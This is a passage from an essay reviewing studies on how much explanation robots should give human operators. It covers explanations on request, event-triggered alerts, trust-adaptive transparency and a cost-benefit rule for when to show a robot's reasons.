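Five of the ten participants fixed the fault with the brief version, and eight fixed it with the fuller one. Even if those eight included all five who succeeded with the brief version, a difference this large would arise by chance about 25% of the time.

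The failures illustrate a weakness of the design, which gave the user the remedy they needed to continue only if they asked the right question. When the robot didn't recognise a question, it only asked for a different one. A better first message would have been "Wrong cube: please swap it", with further detail on request.

Operators also can't ask about a mistake they haven't noticed, and few people in Hauptman and colleagues' network exercise asked for more information even though they could. In *Levels of explanation*, Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024) cite a search-and-rescue study by Chiou and colleagues comparing robots that always explained, explained when asked or never explained. The best strategy was for the robot to volunteer information in moderation.

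Giving detail on request doesn't prevent overload if the basic display is already crowded. Verhagen included explanations on request in TEAMS, a system for firefighting robots that suggests destinations and drives the robot to the one the operator chooses. Four people tried both TEAMS and a remotely driven robot. They valued TEAMS's suggestions and automatic driving, although they covered less ground with it. But 26 people who only watched videos of the two systems rated the workload of TEAMS higher, and some thought it presented too much information. People who had used TEAMS suggested removing a chart and merging its two maps.

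TEAMS differed from the remotely driven robot in both autonomy and information, so comparing the two can't show whether explanations on request helped. Verhagen recommends comparing explanations that users choose with explanations the robot chooses for them.

### Responding to events

Event rules let the robot send information without waiting for the operator to ask. The adaptive rescue robot of 2022 used such rules to shorten its messages when it had already explained something or when time was running out.

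A robot can instead speak at regular intervals, although it then keeps talking when nothing has changed. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog that explained its path in messages of up to eight words. Two blind or visually impaired people and ten sighted people wearing eye masks followed it along a corridor. They generally gave the highest ratings to a version that described obstacles and the planned route every three seconds. They gave lower ratings to a version that spoke every two seconds, but it also used a longer history of camera images, so the frequency may not be the reason.

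In the telepresence study by Kumar and colleagues, an event changed the robot's autonomy as well as its messages. A robot drove itself through a simulated clinic until it met an obstacle. It then stopped and told a remote operator how to steer around it. Sixty students took part, half with no time limit and half with 70 seconds for each obstacle. Everyone tried three levels of explanation:

- At the high level, the robot gave eight separate instructions, such as "Turn left 90 degrees", and waited for the operator to complete each one.
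- At the medium level, it combined these into four instructions, such as "Turn left and move forward", and again waited after each.
- At the low level, it listed all the turns in one message before the operator started.

Operators did worst with the low level whether or not they had a time limit. They took longer, hit the obstacle more often and made more wrong moves. This supports giving instructions as the operator needs them, but the low level's single message was incomplete as well as early, because it left out when to move forward.

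Kumar and colleagues had expected the medium level to work best under time pressure and the high level to work best without it. With a time limit, the two levels did not differ significantly on any measure. Without one, operators had fewer collisions, made fewer wrong moves and needed less help from the experimenter with the high level. The researchers conclude that a robot should adapt its explanations to the situation.

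The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because a significant difference in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The researchers did not test the interaction between time limit and level of explanation. In interviews, 13 of the 30 people with a time limit preferred the high level, compared with 16 of the 30 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of those who preferred it under pressure said that detailed instructions calmed them, so urgency is not always a reason to say less. The study also doesn't show when operators want reasons, because its messages were steering instructions.

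An event rule can also change a display without adding words. The bar in *Robot Health Indicator* turned from green to amber to red as obstacles or sensor noise degraded a simulated robot's performance. Eight operators could switch between automatic and manual driving while comparing pairs of 3D shapes. With the bar, they drove manually 65% of the time the robot was in poor condition, compared with 45% without it (p = 0.02).

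Accuracy on the shapes fell from 95% to 90%, also a significant difference, so the bar took some attention away from the other work. One participant found amber confusing because it didn't indicate what to do. Novices relied more on the colours, while experienced operators wanted more information behind them. A designer could combine two of the designs by having an event trigger a short warning and letting the operator ask for details.

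### Estimating the operator's trust and workload

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that estimates the operator's trust and workload and uses those estimates to choose how much information to show. They tested it in an online game in which people searched 15 buildings per mission as fast as possible. Before each search, a robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour.

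Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside. Searching in heavy armour took 7 seconds either way. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time, which participants did not know.

At low transparency, the robot gave only its report and recommendation. At medium transparency, it added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected. At high transparency, it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building, so people could look for gunmen themselves.

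The researchers first had people play one mission at each level. They used data from 196 of them to build a model known as a partially observable Markov decision process. It represents a situation whose true state can't be seen directly and has to be inferred. The system works in five steps:

1. It treats the person's trust as either high or low, and does the same for workload.
2. It predicts how each may change after the next recommendation. The prediction depends on the armour recommended, whether the previous recommendation was right, and the transparency level.
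3. It observes whether the person accepts the recommendation and how long they take.
4. It updates its estimates, treating acceptance as a sign of high trust and a slow response as a sign of high workload.
5. For the next building, it chooses the transparency level with the best expected score, taking later buildings into account.

The model expects a person with high trust to accept 97.9% of recommendations, and a person with low trust to accept only 0.3%. Suppose it puts the chance of high trust at 87% just before a decision. If the person then rejects the recommendation, the updated chance is

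(0.87 × 0.021) / (0.87 × 0.021 + 0.13 × 0.997) ≈ 0.12.

If the person accepts the recommendation, the chance rises above 99.9%. One decision therefore almost determines the estimate, and the model's "trust" is closer to reliance than to the trust a questionnaire measures. The model can't distinguish someone who accepts a recommendation after checking the images from someone who accepts it without looking.

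The workload estimate has a similar problem, because a slow response may only mean that the robot showed the operator more. Average response times were about 0.7 seconds in the model's low-workload state and 3.0 seconds in its high-workload state, but looking at seven images takes time even when it is easy.

### Choosing between speed and accuracy

The system scores each transparency level with a weighted sum:

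score = −*ζ* × (search time, including any penalty) − (1 − *ζ*) × (response time)

The designer sets the weight *ζ* between 0 and 1. At *ζ* = 0.5, a second spent deciding counts as much as a second lost to a bad choice of armour. At *ζ* = 0.95, a second lost to a bad choice counts 19 times as much as a second spent deciding.

With *ζ* at 0.5, the system never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. With *ζ* at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when it was nearly certain that trust was high. It therefore gave the most information to the people who seemed most likely to accept a recommendation without the images.

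This makes sense for light armour. A person who always followed a recommendation to wear it would spend an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds searching each of those buildings, compared with 7 seconds in heavy armour. Unless people could tell when the robot was wrong, they would have done better to ignore that recommendation.

Akash and colleagues then tested the system on two new groups, keeping data from 100 people in one and 97 in the other. Among the fixed levels, high transparency led to the best decisions, while low and medium transparency led to faster ones. All three adaptive versions fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both decision quality and speed. The version with *ζ* = 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency.

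The adaptive system let a designer choose a compromise between speed and accuracy, but it did not beat the best fixed level on either measure. A robot that showed the thermal images for a random third of the buildings would probably also fall between the extremes. To show that estimating trust and workload helps, the researchers would have to compare the adaptive system with a random one that showed the images equally often.

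They acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other, which their model ignores. They also built the model from missions with a fixed transparency level, but the adaptive system sometimes changed levels rapidly between buildings.

A more autonomous robot would make it harder to infer the operator's state from their behavior. In the study by Akash and colleagues, participants accepted or rejected every recommendation, which gave the system 15 observations per mission. If a robot acts alone, its operator may do nothing for an hour because they trust it, are busy or have left the room. Akash and colleagues note that extending the method to automated actions would require new observations, actions and scores.

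A robot could instead use the operator's bodily signals, which don't depend on the operator making choices. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent using operators' physiological data received an average trust rating of 3.54 out of 5, compared with 3.20 and 3.04 for two other agents. However, the agent adjusted how much it automated, not what it told people, and the ratings don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

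### Predicting whether the operator can help

A robot can also predict what the operator could achieve, without estimating how they feel. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trained a system on 134 simulated missions to decide when an exploring robot should alert its operator. During training, the system learned to predict whether the robot would make progress alone and whether human help would lead to progress. It sent most of its alerts when the robot seemed unlikely to make progress alone, especially if help seemed likely to work.

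Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking the objects it had detected. Each did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with fixed rules and one with the learned system. The fixed rules triggered an alert if the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned system |
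|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to successful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned system sent fewer alerts than the fixed rules, yet people explored more and reported less workload with it. Workload was highest without alerts, probably because people had to keep checking whether the robot was stuck. Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the benefit.

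In a separate simulation, Jiang and colleagues tried a simpler rule that sent an alert when predicted progress was low and predicted help was high enough. Its gain in explored area over the fixed rules was nearly 60% of the learned system's gain. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit from a rule that operators can understand. The alerts were requests for help, though, and the experiment did not test whether the robot should also give reasons.

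### When a reason is worth reading

A similar rule could decide when to show a reason. It would show one if

(chance the action is wrong) × (added chance the operator catches the mistake) × (time saved by catching it) > reading time.

The added chance is how much more likely an operator is to catch a mistake when the robot gives a reason. If operators catch 20% of mistakes without a reason and 50% with one, the added chance is 0.3. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that 5% of a robot's actions are wrong and that a reason takes 2 seconds to read.

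| Situation | Expected time saved | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs 60 seconds, and the added chance is 0.3 | 0.05 × 0.3 × 60 = 0.9 seconds | Leave the reason out |
| A mistake costs 600 seconds, and the added chance is 0.3 | 0.05 × 0.3 × 600 = 9 seconds | Show the reason |
| A mistake costs 600 seconds, but the operator can rarely intervene, so the added chance is 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 600 = 1.5 seconds | Log the reason for later |

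If the added chance is 0.3, the reason is worth showing when a mistake wastes more than 2 / (0.05 × 0.3), or about 133, seconds.

Wright and colleagues' convoy experiments give real values for two of the terms. A third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, and in the first experiment, naming the hazard raised people's chance of catching a wrong one by 0.35. With these values, a 2-second reason would save time on average if a mistake wasted more than about 17 seconds.

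In the second experiment, where people had the fuller map, the added chance was only about 0.02. If we take that small difference at face value, a mistake would have to waste about 300 seconds for a reason to be worth giving. RoboLeader had the same autonomy level in both experiments, so the value of a reason can depend heavily on what else the operator can see.

### How autonomy changes the calculation

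Raising a robot's autonomy can move every term in either direction.

| Term | Why it may rise with autonomy | Why it may fall with autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong | The robot takes on harder decisions | People give high autonomy mainly to reliable robots |
| Added chance of catching the mistake | The operator checks less without a prompt | The action may be over before the operator can stop it |
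| Time saved | A mistake can go further before anyone notices | By the time the operator steps in, there may be little left to save |
| Cost of reading | The operator has to break off other work | A supervisor with no other work has time to read |

Suppose a delivery robot stops asking its operator to approve each route and now travels for ten minutes before anyone checks on it. Catching a wrong turn early then saves more time, so it may become worth showing the operator the robot's reason for choosing a route. But if the robot also loses radio contact as soon as it leaves, the operator can't use that reason during the trip. A fixed pairing of autonomy level and amount of information would treat these two cases alike.

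### What the rule leaves out

The rule includes only the benefit of catching mistakes, but a reason can also lead an operator to stop a robot that was right. Suppose this happens for 1% of the right actions, and each needless stop wastes 60 seconds. With 95% of actions right, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.01 × 60 = 0.57 seconds per action. This loss barely matters if the reason saves 9 seconds, but it cancels most of a saving of 0.9 seconds.

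The rule also doesn't count what an operator learns from seeing a reason. If seeing one reason saved a new operator a tenth of a second on each of the next 100 trips, it would save 10 seconds in total, even if the robot's current action was almost certainly right. The rule doesn't cover accountability either, so a robot should log its reasons even when it doesn't show them to the operator.

Some consequences are hard to convert into seconds. A designer who treated an injury as a ten-minute delay would set the threshold far too high. The rule also doesn't account for the operator's need for reassurance.

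The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance that the robot is wrong. A robot may misread a sign and still be confident, so under the rule it would stay quiet when its operator most needs to know what it saw. Operators could also come to assume that silence means all is well. Designers can reduce this danger by estimating the error rate from past results in similar conditions, and by making the robot explain some actions, such as entering an occupied room, however confident it is.
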